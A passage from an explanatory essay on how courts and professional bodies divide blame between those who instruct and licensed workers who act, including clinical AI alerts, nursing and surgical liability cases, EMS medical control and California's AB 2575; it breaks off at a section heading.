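# Who answers for the harm when an AI instructs a licensed worker

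## How blame is divided between the one who instructs and the one who acts

In medicine and aviation, one person often decides on a step and another carries it out. A physician prescribes a drug and a nurse gives it; an air traffic controller assigns an altitude and a pilot flies to it. Courts, licensing boards and prosecutors have had decades to work out how to divide the blame when harm results. Software has begun to take over some of the deciding. It calculates doses, flags patients for urgent treatment and in some hospitals drafts the orders that nurses work from. In this section, the instructing party is the person, organisation or system that decides on a step and tells someone else to take it. The acting worker is the licensed person who carries it out.

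At a hospital in San Francisco, the electronic record called for a 16-year-old patient, Pablo Garcia, to swallow 39 pills of the antibiotic Septra. The nurse, Brooke Levitt, had worked there for ten months. Levitt thought the dose looked large and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, so Levitt scanned the barcode on the first pill instead. The scan confirmed 39. Garcia took them all, had a grand mal seizure some hours later and stopped breathing, but survived, according to The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016). The error began with a wrong number in one field. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital physicians, reported that the system flagged the dose as excessive at each safety check, and that each time a person allowed it.

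The hospital ran an ordinary record system, and no AI decided the dose. The candidates for blame still include whoever typed the number, the colleagues who let the warnings pass, the hospital, the company that built the system, and Levitt, who handed over the pills.

### What it means to answer for harm

Accountability takes four forms, and a case can lead to one without the others. A court can order a wrongdoer to pay damages to the injured person. A licensing board can restrict, suspend or revoke a professional's licence, which may end a career but does not compensate the patient. A prosecutor can seek criminal punishment. The people involved may also have to explain themselves to the patient, the family or the public.

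Accountability falls unevenly on the one who instructs and the one who acts. A nurse can lose a licence, and a software company has no equivalent. Prison is a far greater threat to individuals than to firms. The two roles also differ in how much they explain. Levitt, the nurse, later wept as she told Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, what she had been thinking that night, whereas a developer may treat the workings of its product as a trade secret.

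Punishment can also make care less safe. Wachter (2007), in *When is a Medical Error a Crime?*, described the founding rule of the modern patient-safety movement as "Thou Shalt Not Blame". The movement held that most errors come from faulty systems, and that staff who fear blame hide the information a hospital needs to prevent the next error.

### Negligence and the rules on who pays

Most claims for damages after medical harm are negligence claims. Negligence has four elements: the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care; the defendant breached it by falling below the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably careful professional of the same kind would have done in the same situation; the breach caused the harm; and the law compensates that kind of harm. The claimant must prove breach and causation on the balance of probabilities, meaning that each is more likely than not.

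A bad outcome does not by itself make a professional negligent. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, sets out how English courts judge a professional's conduct. Under *Bolam* (1957), a doctor who follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts is not negligent. *Bolitho* (1997) added that the accepted practice must have a logical basis. Courts also treat following clinical guidelines as strong evidence of reasonable care, and they expect a physician who departs from them to explain why.

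A worker who follows a written protocol therefore starts with a defence, while one who refuses has to justify the refusal, even if it was right. In Levitt's case, the argument would be about breach, meaning whether a reasonably careful nurse, facing a dose that looked wrong and a scan that confirmed it, would have stopped and called someone.

A nurse who is found negligent seldom pays the damages alone. Vicarious liability makes one party, typically an employer, answer for the negligence of another, typically its employee, even if the first party did nothing wrong. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, stress that the employee must first have done wrong. The hospital may pay, but the payment depends on a finding that a particular nurse or doctor fell short. A court may also treat a hospital nurse as the "borrowed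 servant" of a surgeon who controls the task, which makes the nurse the surgeon's temporary employee. These rules don't fit software well. Berz points out that AI systems are not employees but proprietary tools that distant companies design and control.

When several parties are at fault, the amount the patient receives depends on whether their liability is several or joint and several. Suppose a jury sets damages at $1 million and assigns 70 per cent of the fault to a software company, 20 per cent to the hospital and 10 per cent to the nurse, and the company is bankrupt. Under several liability, each owes only its own percentage, so the patient collects $300,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient can demand the full $1 million from the hospital, which must then try to recover the company's $700,000 share through a claim called contribution. In England, a clinician can seek contribution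 from a developer under a 1978 statute, but Lawton and colleagues warn that the clinician must first establish that the developer is itself liable, and that the developer may have excluded such claims by contract.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

Negligence requires that somebody fell short. Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that with some machines nobody does. He held that people are justly responsible for an action only if they have control over it, which means that they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual passes control from the maker to the user. Somebody who burns the house down while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible. When a machine goes on learning in use, neither maker nor user can predict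 what it will do, so neither has the control that responsibility requires. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept harms for which it can justly hold nobody responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is software that researchers built to diagnose lung cancer from biopsy images. They tuned it to miss almost no cancers, which meant it sometimes reported cancer in healthy patients. In a footnote, Matthias rejected the idea of having a human expert check each result and take responsibility for it, because the software was meant for places that had no senior pathologist. The same reasoning applies to a nurse or paramedic who acts on a program's instruction. The worker is present but has control only if they know enough to spot the mistake, and Matthias held that supervision fails wherever the machine has better information than its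 operator.

Matthias mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is in court, where vicarious liability already makes a blameless employer pay. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) divides the gap into four separate problems.

- A culpability gap exists when people contribute to a wrongful harm but each has a legitimate excuse, because none of them could reasonably have predicted or prevented it.
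- A moral accountability gap is a loss of the ability to give reasons. Their example is a doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis to the patient because it came from a system whose reasoning neither the doctor nor, to a large extent, its designers can follow.
- A public accountability gap affects citizens. When a government agency moves its decisions into a contractor's software, the people subject to those decisions may find no one able or willing to explain them.
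- An active responsibility gap concerns the time before any harm, when the people who build or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent it, or lack the skill or motivation to fulfil it. They mention soldiers who know the law of war but have too little training, or too little capacity to resist pressure from superiors, to use a new weapon lawfully.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argued that the problem does not originate with learning machines. Bureaucracies and corporations have long produced harms to which many people contributed a little, but no one contributed enough to be clearly to blame. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. The 39-pill dose is an example, because nothing in the system was learning and everyone who let the dose through could point to another safeguard.

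*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how, when a harm has no clear author, people may blame the human nearest the failure, even though that person had limited control over it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline attributing the accident primarily to human error. Elish accepts that the operators'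 actions made the accident worse, but argues that they received a disproportionate share of the blame, because the designers of the control room and the managers who cut corners on valve testing had shaped what the operators could know and do.

The same pattern can extend to criminal law. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, sat behind the wheel. Elish noted that the driver might be charged with vehicular manslaughter. These few notorious accidents were chosen because they fit the pattern, so they show that blame can settle on the nearest human but not how often it does.

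Lawton and colleagues, a group of British clinicians, lawyers and engineers, call the hospital clinician a potential "liability sink", by analogy with the heat sink that draws unwanted heat out of a machine. Usually, software makes a recommendation and a clinician accepts or replaces it. Under guidance from the National Health Service in England, a professional must take the final decision and may be legally accountable for it. A patient who wants compensation therefore has good reason to sue the clinician rather than the developer. To win a product claim, the patient would have to find and prove a defect in an opaque system, using expensive experts, under an English statute of 1987 that apparently does not count software as a product unless it comes with hardware. A negligence claim against the clinician needs less evidence, and the clinician's employer, which can pay, can be held vicariously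 liable. This is a forecast based on the structure of English law, not a count of judgments.

Professional bodies have partly accepted the position. *ANA Releases Landmark Consensus Report on Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* (Pennic, 2026) reports the American Nurses Association's view that AI must support nursing judgement and that nurses remain the final accountable decision-makers. This principle defends nurses' authority, but it also identifies them as the people to name in a claim.

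### An objection: bridges collapse too

Some philosophers doubt that responsibility gaps are a problem. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that bridges and buildings sometimes collapse although everyone took reasonable precautions, and that society accepts this. The same can hold for AI if the technology lowers the total risk and keeps the risk to each person as small as possible, and if engineers hold failures to the lowest technically feasible level. If a machine that meets those conditions still kills someone, nobody is culpable and nobody has suffered an injustice.

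Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are unavoidable and morally acceptable, but they call the argument comparing AI with bridge-building "close to question-begging". They argue that engineers know what reasonable care in building a bridge consists of, so an inquiry can tell an unavoidable collapse from a careless one. Whether anyone can set such standards for designing, using and regulating AI is still in dispute.

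The reply is persuasive while the standards are missing. It weakens as hospitals and regulators write down how to test a tool, when to trust it and who has to watch it, because investigators can then judge conduct against those standards. The objection also deals only with culpability. A patient injured in a blameless accident still has medical bills, and Matthias himself noted that societies spread such costs through taxes and insurance.

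### The test for each case

A rule that achieves compensation, prevention or explanation may fail at one of the others. Compensation depends on whether the injured person can recover damages from someone, prevention on whether the cost reaches whoever could have prevented the harm, and explanation on whether anyone can be disciplined or made to explain.

If all three answers are yes, someone still answers for the harm under the rule when software replaces the instructor. If all three are no, there is a complete responsibility gap. Mixed answers need more care. For example, a patient may recover full damages from a hospital while only the nurse who pressed the button is found at fault and has a licence at risk. The first and third answers are then yes, but the nurse has become a moral crumple zone.

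On paper, blame for the 39-pill overdose would be divided roughly this way. A finding of negligence against any employee would have let Garcia recover from the hospital. Levitt could have prevented the overdose with a phone call, but so could the people who dismissed the earlier warnings, and the hospital was far better placed than a nurse ten months into the job to change how the system handled dose entry and displayed alerts. A rule that held only Levitt responsible would have left that system unchanged.

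### Advice and orders

Blame also depends on whether the worker received advice or an order. A worker may weigh advice against other evidence and reject it, so one who follows bad advice can be at fault for that choice. With an order, the worker's employer or superior expects it to be carried out, and refusing has consequences for the worker. A worker who carries out a bad order can therefore blame whoever gave it, unless the danger was obvious.

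Makers of clinical software have reasons to call their products advice. Lawton and colleagues observe that a system positioned as clinical support rather than as a diagnostic tool reaches the market more cheaply and quickly. The label also leaves the clinician with the decision and the liability for it.

An AI alert can in effect become an order when a protocol and a superior back it, even if the hospital calls the AI a tool. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* gives the account of Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, who was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and the charge nurse followed protocol and told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that her failing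 kidneys could not clear the fluid, so it might build up in her lungs. The charge nurse cited the alert and repeated the instruction. Hart refused, and a physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. The hospital said it regards AI as a tool that supports its staff's judgement and does not supersede it.

A worker can more easily treat an AI's output as advice if it comes with reasons. *Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) contrasts an "Oracle", which gives an answer without explanation, with an "AI Colleague", which explains itself, and argues that the difference should affect how liability is divided between the clinician or hospital and the manufacturer. A nurse can check an AI's reasons against the catheter in front of them, but can only follow or refuse an unexplained alert.

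*The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) describes a "double bind" in American malpractice law, under which physicians bear responsibility both for following harmful AI recommendations and for ignoring helpful ones. Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, gives the example of an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a benign cyst while an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. Accepting the tool's assessment may mean a needless and possibly harmful procedure. Overriding it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient and, if the tool was right, facing liability for a delayed cancer diagnosis. The endocrinologist is formally free to disagree, but the extra work and legal risk push towards agreement.

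In Hart's emergency department, the alert reached the bedside through a named, licensed person, and Hart could argue with that person. Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, describe a nursing shift in which such a person is harder to find. Their nurse, Susan, is a composite based on real nurses' experiences. She tries to make sense of AI-generated orders for a patient, looks for errors and suggests corrections. A virtual nurse, whose name and location she never learns, sends her to another room. Wells and Park found that hospitals often expect nurses to work with such tools without guidance on who is responsible when a tool makes an error.

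## Surgeons, nurses and the duty to question an order

Surgeons in American hospitals usually give orders to nurses and junior doctors whom the hospital employs. When a nurse makes a mistake, the patient has to establish whether the surgeon or the hospital is responsible. American courts have changed their view on this more than once, and each time they argued about who controlled the nurse.

### The captain of the ship

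In December 1943 an obstetrician at the Jewish Hospital in Philadelphia delivered a baby by caesarean section. The mother bled heavily and needed the surgeon's full attention, so he handed the newborn to a hospital intern, who was to tie the cord and put silver nitrate in the baby's eyes to prevent infection. Silver nitrate is caustic, and the proper dose is one or two drops in each eye, followed by prompt rinsing. According to a nurse who was there, the intern squirted it from a syringe, once into the left eye and twice into the right, and did not rinse. The child lost her right eye, and the left was permanently scarred.

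The family argued that the intern had been the surgeon's employee for the length of the operation, and did not accuse the surgeon himself of any mistake. The trial judge dismissed the claim, but in *McConnell v. Williams* (1949) the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania ruled that a jury should decide it. The court applied the borrowed-servant test, under which the employer is whoever had the right, at the moment of the negligence, to control both the task and how it was done, whether or not they used that right. The surgeon had testified that everyone in the operating room was subject to his orders. The court quoted an earlier judgment that "Responsibility is commensurate with authority" and compared his authority to that of a ship's captain over all on board.

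A dissenting judge objected that the surgeon had not hired or paid the intern and could not dismiss him. The judge also pointed out that charities, including this hospital, were not liable for their employees' negligence. If the surgeon had not been liable, the child could have recovered only from the intern. LSU Law Center's *Hospital Employees* traces both the captain-of-the-ship and borrowed-servant doctrines to this charitable immunity. The doctrines gave patients someone to sue when the hospital was immune.

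Pennsylvania's courts then stretched the idea. In *Yorston v. Pennell* (1959), a majority of the state's Supreme Court upheld a surgeon's liability for the acts of an intern and a resident. A dissenting justice noted that the surgeon had not been present and that the injured person was not his private patient. In *Rockwell v. Kaplan* (1961), the court relied on a surgeon's admission that the anaesthetist would have had to obey an order from him to stop. A separate opinion objected that the surgeon had not ordered the drug that caused the trouble and learned of it only hours afterwards. The surgeon's responsibility for other staff did end with the operation. In *Shull v. Schwartz*, the court did not hold the surgeon liable when an intern failed to remove two stitches.

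Texas rejected the captain-of-the-ship doctrine in 1977. Sylvia Caldwell's surgeon, C. F. Sparger, closed her abdomen with a sponge still inside after the nurses counted the sponges and reported that the numbers matched. The jury found the nurses negligent, cleared Sparger and declined to find that the nurses were his borrowed servants. An appeal court held him liable anyway, as captain of the ship. The Supreme Court of Texas reversed that decision in *Sparger v. Worley Hospital, Inc* (1977) and called the doctrine "a false special rule of agency". It noted that a real captain doesn't answer personally for every sailor's misconduct, and that the Pennsylvania court had only used the ship as an analogy before sending its case to a jury. By then, Pennsylvania's judges had returned to the ordinary borrowed-servant test.

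Under that test, the facts suggested that the hospital was responsible. It had hired the nurses and assigned them to the operation, and its manual set out how to count sponges, whoever was operating. Sparger had not told the nurses to count them. The court first let the judgment against the hospital stand, but on rehearing it sent the case back so that the lower court could consider whether the jury's finding on control went against the weight of the evidence.

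Justice Sam Johnson dissented. The nurses had testified that they followed a surgeon's orders without question, and Sparger had asked for a second count. Johnson argued that a surgeon who lacked the right to control the team could still be negligent for not insisting on that right, and that the threat of liability would push surgeons to add safeguards. His argument is good where the surgeon sets the procedure, but at Worley Hospital the written procedure came from the hospital, which was better placed to correct it for later patients.

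### An unclear order: Norton v. Argonaut

In the operating-room cases, courts decide who pays for a nurse's mistake. These cases give less guidance on when following an order is itself a mistake, which was the issue in *Norton v. Argonaut Insurance Company* (Louisiana Court of Appeal, 1962).

Robyn Norton was three months old, weighed about 11 pounds and had a congenital heart defect. Her cardiologist, John Stotler, had prescribed Lanoxin, a brand of the heart drug digoxin, which is poisonous in overdose. Her mother gave her 2.5 cc a day by mouth, in a liquid form called the elixir. On Saturday, 2 January 1960, Stotler told the mother to give 3 cc that day instead. He then wrote on the hospital's order sheet: "Give 3.0 cc lanoxin today for 1 dose only". He did not write that the dose was oral or that the mother was giving it.

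Lanoxin also came in an injectable form five times as strong. The elixir held 0.05 mg of the drug per cc and the injectable form 0.25 mg, so 3 cc of the elixir contained 0.15 mg and 3 cc of the injectable form contained 0.75 mg. The usual daily dose for a child of Robyn's weight was about 0.11 mg.

Florence Evans, the senior nurse on duty, had worked mostly in administration for several years. She was helping on the children's unit because its only registered nurse was busy with an emergency. Evans did not know that Lanoxin came in an oral form. Three cc seemed a lot to inject into a baby, so she asked a colleague whether Robyn had received the drug before, and she looked through the chart. She asked Charles Beskin, a heart surgeon consulted on the case. By her account he answered, "If that's what he said, that's what he meant to give." She also asked Ruiz, another doctor on the unit. Then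 she injected the 3 cc, half into each buttock. Robyn died an hour and a quarter later.

Beskin testified that he thought Evans was asking about the quantity of the oral medicine. Ruiz thought she meant a single cc by injection, and said he had advised her to speak to the doctor who wrote the order. Evans never called Stotler, although he could be reached by telephone. Robyn's mother called him after the injection, and he rang the ward as soon as he heard about it.

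The court found Evans negligent for giving a drug she did not know and for not calling the prescriber. It held that a nurse in doubt must make "absolutely certain" what dose the doctor intended and how it should be given. All the nurses who testified agreed that the better practice was to ask the doctor who wrote the order. Evans asked other people instead, so she had to make herself understood beyond any possibility of error.

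Stotler's insurer argued that, by local custom, an order that named no route meant by mouth. The other doctors did not support this, and several said the better practice was to state the route. The insurer also argued that Evans's mistake was so extreme that it broke the link between the order and the death, making it an intervening or superseding cause. The court disagreed. It reasoned that a doctor who knows a nurse will carry out an order must make it clear to that nurse, particularly as the nurse is not expected to know as much about the drug. When a drug comes in two forms and the staff measure both in cc, a vague order makes this mix-up foreseeable.

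The court held Evans, the hospital's insurer and Stotler's insurer liable *in solido*, Louisiana's term for joint and several liability. It cut the jury's awards to $5,000 for each parent, plus expenses. The hospital's director of nursing had meanwhile begun requiring nurses to record the route for every drug and to assume it is by mouth unless the doctor says otherwise. This division of blame did well on the test of compensation, prevention and explanation. The parents could recover damages, the hospital changed its practice, and both the doctor who gave the order and the nurse who carried it out had to account for their choices.

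### The hospital's own duty

In Louisiana the hospital's insurer paid because a hospital nurse was negligent. Three years later, in *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the Supreme Court of Illinois held a hospital responsible for its own failings as well.

Dorrence Darling, aged 18, broke his leg in a college football game in November 1960. John Alexander, the doctor on emergency call, set it in a plaster cast. Darling's toes became swollen and dark, then cold and numb. Over three days Alexander notched the cast, cut it back and finally split it with a saw, cutting the leg on both sides. One witness said the smell in the room was the worst he had known since the Second World War. Darling stayed in the hospital another eleven days before moving to one in St. Louis, where surgeons could not save the leg and amputated it below the knee. Alexander settled for $40,000,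 and the court reduced the jury's $150,000 verdict against the first hospital by that amount.

The hospital argued that only a licensed individual may practise medicine, so it had no power to command or forbid anything a physician did. It also argued that it was not liable for a nurse who carried out a physician's order, unless the order was obviously dangerous. The court upheld the verdict on two grounds. First, the jury could find that the hospital had too few nurses able to recognise gangrene and report it. Second, it could find that the hospital should have reviewed Alexander's work or required him to consult a specialist. The second ground applies even if no nurse did anything wrong.

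The judgment also extended the nurse's duty. In Louisiana the nurse had to clear up an ambiguous order with the doctor who wrote it. In Illinois nurses who saw the leg dying had to tell the attending physician and, if he did nothing, the hospital authorities. The court also abolished charitable immunity in Illinois for future cases, which removed one of the main reasons for holding surgeons liable for hospital staff.

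### Supervising someone without controlling them

Physician assistants and nurse practitioners examine and diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, often while the responsible physician is elsewhere. Many US states require physician assistants to have a supervising or collaborating physician, while many let nurse practitioners work without one. Whether the physician answers for their mistakes depends on the legal basis of the claim.

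Suppose a physician assistant sends home a man with chest pain, who then dies of a heart attack. If the physician owns the practice and employs the assistant, the physician is vicariously liable for the assistant's negligence, however careful the physician was. If a hospital employs them both, the family must usually prove that the physician supervised negligently, for example by letting an untrained assistant see chest-pain patients alone or by failing to answer a call. Some state laws make the supervising physician responsible for the assistant's care in general. Elsewhere, a physician who supervised properly owes nothing, and the family's claims are against the assistant and the hospital.

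A clinician who has to check an AI system's output is in a similar position, overseeing the work without controlling how it is done. A negligent-supervision standard would be fair to that clinician because it asks only for reasonable checking. But when a careful physician supervises a careless assistant, the family can still sue the assistant and the assistant's employer, whereas a patient harmed by a faulty program cannot sue the program. If the clinician checked its output carefully, the patient recovers nothing unless the hospital or the developer is liable for its own fault or the law treats the program as a defective product.

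### Software in the surgeon's place

If a program had told the Philadelphia intern how much silver nitrate to use, it could not have borrowed him as an employee, because a program cannot employ anyone and has no money to pay damages. The borrowed-servant test would still be somewhat useful, because it depends on who had the right to control what the worker did. With software, the candidates are the hospital that installed it and the company that supplies it.

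There is a stronger case that the hospital has control. It chooses the tool and can switch it off, decides which alerts reach which staff, writes the policy on how to respond, and can discipline a nurse who ignores that policy. A protocol that requires nurses to start fluids when the software flags sepsis resembles the sponge-count manual at Worley Hospital, because the hospital wrote the rule and the rule applies no matter who is on duty.

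The company controls how the model turns a patient's data into an alert, but it does not control the nurse. Some American courts use nine questions, listed by the Supreme Court of Texas, to decide who has borrowed a worker. They include who pays the worker and who can dismiss them, and a software company does neither. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania also distinguished between lending a surgeon an intern and supplying "mere mechanical implements or medicines", and a judge could easily treat software as an implement. If so, a patient could sue the company only for its own mistakes in design or warnings, not for the nurse's mistakes.

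The legal position may change if the company also supplies staff. According to the law firm Horty Springer's summary of *St. Joseph Hosp. v. Wolff*, a 2002 Texas decision, a resident doctor on placement was the borrowed employee of the institution that supervised him there, so his home hospital was not liable for his mistake. A patient could use the same reasoning against a contractor whose remote staff direct bedside nurses in detail.

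The Illinois decision offers a patient a way to recover damages from the hospital without a finding against the nurse. The patient could argue that the hospital failed to test or review a tool that gave its staff instructions, just as the hospital in Charleston had failed to review Alexander's work. The Charleston hospital said it was powerless to command a physician, but a hospital that bought the software and can withdraw it would find it harder to claim it had no control.

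A hospital or developer could still argue that the real cause of the harm was the nurse's failure to override the software. Stotler's insurer made the same kind of argument about Evans and lost, because her misreading was foreseeable. It is just as foreseeable that a busy nurse will follow an alert when hospital policy says to. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026), as amended in June, would have barred anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed clinical decision software from arguing that a worker's failure to override it was a superseding cause. California law already stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. The bill would still have let defendants offer evidence of the worker's share of the fault, so a jury could have put part of the blame on the nurse.

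Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), a commentary by the physician Azra Bihorac, notes that the veto message does not discuss the clause on overriding. Newsom objected instead to the part that protected workers from retaliation.

### Questioning an alert

Evans's duty was to telephone Stotler, who had written the order. A nurse who doubts an AI alert usually has no author to call. The people nearby may know only that the alert has appeared, and their reassurance is worth no more than Beskin's was. The charge nurse in Nevada who told Adam Hart to give fluids to a dialysis patient because of the sepsis alert only repeated the instruction without checking it. The barcode scan in San Francisco that confirmed 39 pills also repeated the order without checking it. In Wells and Park, the composite nurse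 Susan cannot find anyone on staff all week who can override the AI scheduling system.

A court that applied the Louisiana rule to an alert would probably expect the nurse to check it against the patient's condition and report any conflict to a physician who can examine the patient and give their own order. Until then, the nurse should not act on the alert unless waiting is more dangerous. If no such physician is available, the failure looks more like the hospital's than the nurse's.

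The duty to question an order assumes that the nurse has time to do so. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that he estimates about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false alarms. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. Kaiser says that its tools support clinicians, that care teams make the decisions, and that it tests and monitors the systems.

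At UC Davis Health, a sensor called BioButton tracked patients' heart rate, temperature and breathing and sent alerts to nurses. Melissa Beebe, a nurse who also represents the nurses' union there, had asked for talks with management before the rollout, and she called the alerts vague. Managers suggested the device could help catch strokes caused by bleeding, but Beebe pointed out that it did not measure the early signs, such as slurred speech. The hospital dropped it after a pilot of about a year, saying it had no clear advantage over existing monitors.

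Surveys suggest that nurses often disagree with software. National Nurses United, the largest American nurses' union, surveyed more than 2,300 nurses and members (Advisory Board, 2024). Half said their employers used algorithms to score how ill patients were, and 69 per cent of that group said the scores differed from their own assessments. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, adds that many members also disagreed with AI-written notes for the next shift. The union campaigns against these systems, and the survey did not establish whether the nurse or the software was right. Trust also seems to depend on familiarity. *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust* describes a survey in which 53 per cent of nurses who use AI trusted it for patient care, compared with 12 per cent of those who don't.

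Some alerts do save valuable time. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of a system that automatically called a hospital's rapid response team when it detected a patient in trouble. The hospital called the team more often, and fewer inpatients died, though the study shows only an association and something else may explain part of the fall in deaths. If results like this hold up, a nurse who ignores a good alert may fall below the standard of care. Physicians face a similar risk. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that they may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit if they disagreed with an AI.

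Nurses who refuse also have to consider the risk to their jobs. The vetoed California bill would have barred employers from punishing a worker solely for overriding the software or for relying on it. It would also have let staff ask how a tool produces its output and how it was tested. The California Nurses Association and the state's labour federation sponsored the bill, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026).

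Hospitals opposed AB 2575. In *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), the California Hospital Association told senators that providers use AI only to assist with care, not to make care decisions. On its page *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)*, the association says the bill would have stopped a hospital from acting against a worker even when an override harmed a patient. That overstates the June text, which protected the override itself but left in place the worker's duty to meet the standard of care. The bill's author, Liz Ortega, told Capitol Weekly that nurses would still have had to follow that standard. Newsom objected more narrowly that the bill would have left the state's Labor Commissioner to judge clinical questions outside that office's expertise.

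On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve a licensed clinician's independent judgement when software informs care. A nurse in California who refuses to follow a bad alert can cite that duty. If the hospital disciplines the nurse anyway, the nurse has to rely on whatever protection employment law and the union contract already provided.

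## Physicians who direct ambulance crews by radio

In the Louisiana case, the nurse should have telephoned the doctor who wrote the order. Such calls are routine for American ambulance crews. Paramedics, and emergency medical technicians (EMTs), who have less training, give drugs and perform procedures before any physician has seen the patient. In most places this would be the illegal practice of medicine without a physician's supervision, as Weaver noted in *What is physician/nurse liability for directing activities of EMTs?*, a legal review from about 2001. Ambulance services call the physician's authority over the crew "medical control."

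### From written protocol to live order

An ambulance service usually has a medical director, a physician who approves its treatment protocols, reviews its calls and decides which paramedics may treat patients. In New York, regional committees write the protocols and may approve the physicians who give live orders, according to Public.Law's copy of *N.Y. Public Health Law Section 3004-A*. New York City's protocols define the minimum standard of care for crews at every level, according to the Regional Emergency Medical Services Council of New York City's *General Operating Procedures* (2019). Many protocols work as standing orders, which let paramedics treat the conditions they describe without asking anyone. This is called offline medical control because the physicians decided in advance.

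If the protocol doesn't fit the patient, or requires a physician's approval for a drug, the paramedic calls for online medical control. The paramedic describes the patient and usually says what they want to do. The physician, or in some systems a specially trained nurse, asks questions and then approves, changes or refuses the request. The paramedic reads the order back so that both can catch a misheard dose, then carries it out and records it.

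The New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court despite its name, described one such call in detail in *Artemiou v City of New York* (2022). In February 2014 Peter Artemiou, aged 52, had an apparent seizure at his office in Manhattan. Michael Kremenizer, a paramedic for New York-Presbyterian Hospital, phoned the fire department's on-call physician, Leila Schneitzer. Kremenizer said that Artemiou weighed 350 pounds and was extremely violent, and that "we are sitting on top of him". Schneitzer asked whether anyone knew his medical history and whether Kremenizer could get close to him. Kremenizer replied that he couldn't get close enough even for a finger-prick test. Schneitzer approved 10 mg of Versed, a sedative that can depress breathing, and had Kremenizer read the order back. The call took one minute and 43 seconds. Artemiou stopped responding within 15 seconds of the injection, and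 his heart stopped. The paramedics revived him, but he died the following month.

The read-back confirmed the drug and the dose, but not whether the crew had checked Artemiou's oxygen level or kept his airway open. His widow's medical expert said the physician should have asked about both before ordering that drug. Schneitzer was miles away and knew only what the paramedic told her. The paramedic had also proposed the sedation, so the worker carrying out the order had helped shape it.

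Live calls to physicians are a small part of ambulance work. *Retrospective Analysis of Emergency Medical Services (EMS) Physician Medical Control Calls* (Rai, Tennyson and Marshall, 2020) covers all 519 recorded calls to one Massachusetts medical centre's physician line in 2016. Crews called the line on fewer than 1 per cent of their responses, although they could also reach hospital physicians over a separate radio system that the study did not cover. The average call lasted about three minutes. In 167 calls a patient was refusing care or transport, 122 calls concerned medication orders, and 64 concerned the level of care a patient needed during a transfer between hospitals.

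The physicians spoke directly to 48 of the patients who were refusing, and five changed their minds. Rai and colleagues did not count how often a physician changed what the crew had planned to do, so the study can't show how much a live order adds to a paramedic's own judgement. An earlier study they cite found that crews gave 86 per cent of treatments under standing orders, with a paramedic error rate of 0.6 per cent. The Massachusetts figures come from a single academic centre and are ten years old, but they suggest most of a physician's instructions now reach the crew in writing.

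### When an order seems wrong

State law and local policy define a paramedic's scope of practice, the drugs and procedures they may use, and a physician's order cannot widen it. The San Francisco EMS Agency's *Physician On-Scene* (2026), a draft policy from February, lets paramedics take direction only from the physician at the base hospital, which directs crews remotely. The exception is a physician at the scene who agrees to direct the care and travel with the patient, but that physician's orders must also stay within the paramedic's scope. A paramedic who receives an order outside it therefore has to decline and ask for another plan. Weaver advised physicians to learn the crews' protocols to avoid giving such orders.

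Under the San Francisco draft, a paramedic who is worried about an on-scene physician's instructions calls the base hospital and files a report. If the medical staff at the scene disagree, they also call, and follow the most conservative option until the base physician decides. A paramedic who believes a colleague's negligence is about to harm the patient must call immediately and report the incident within 24 hours.

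The base physician decides these disputes, and the draft gives no further step to a paramedic who thinks the base physician is wrong. The Louisiana court's rule on unclear orders would apply easily, because the physician who gave the order is on the radio and the paramedic can describe the problem and ask for the order again. A paramedic who says nothing has less excuse than a nurse who couldn't find the prescriber.

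### The medical director supervises but does not employ

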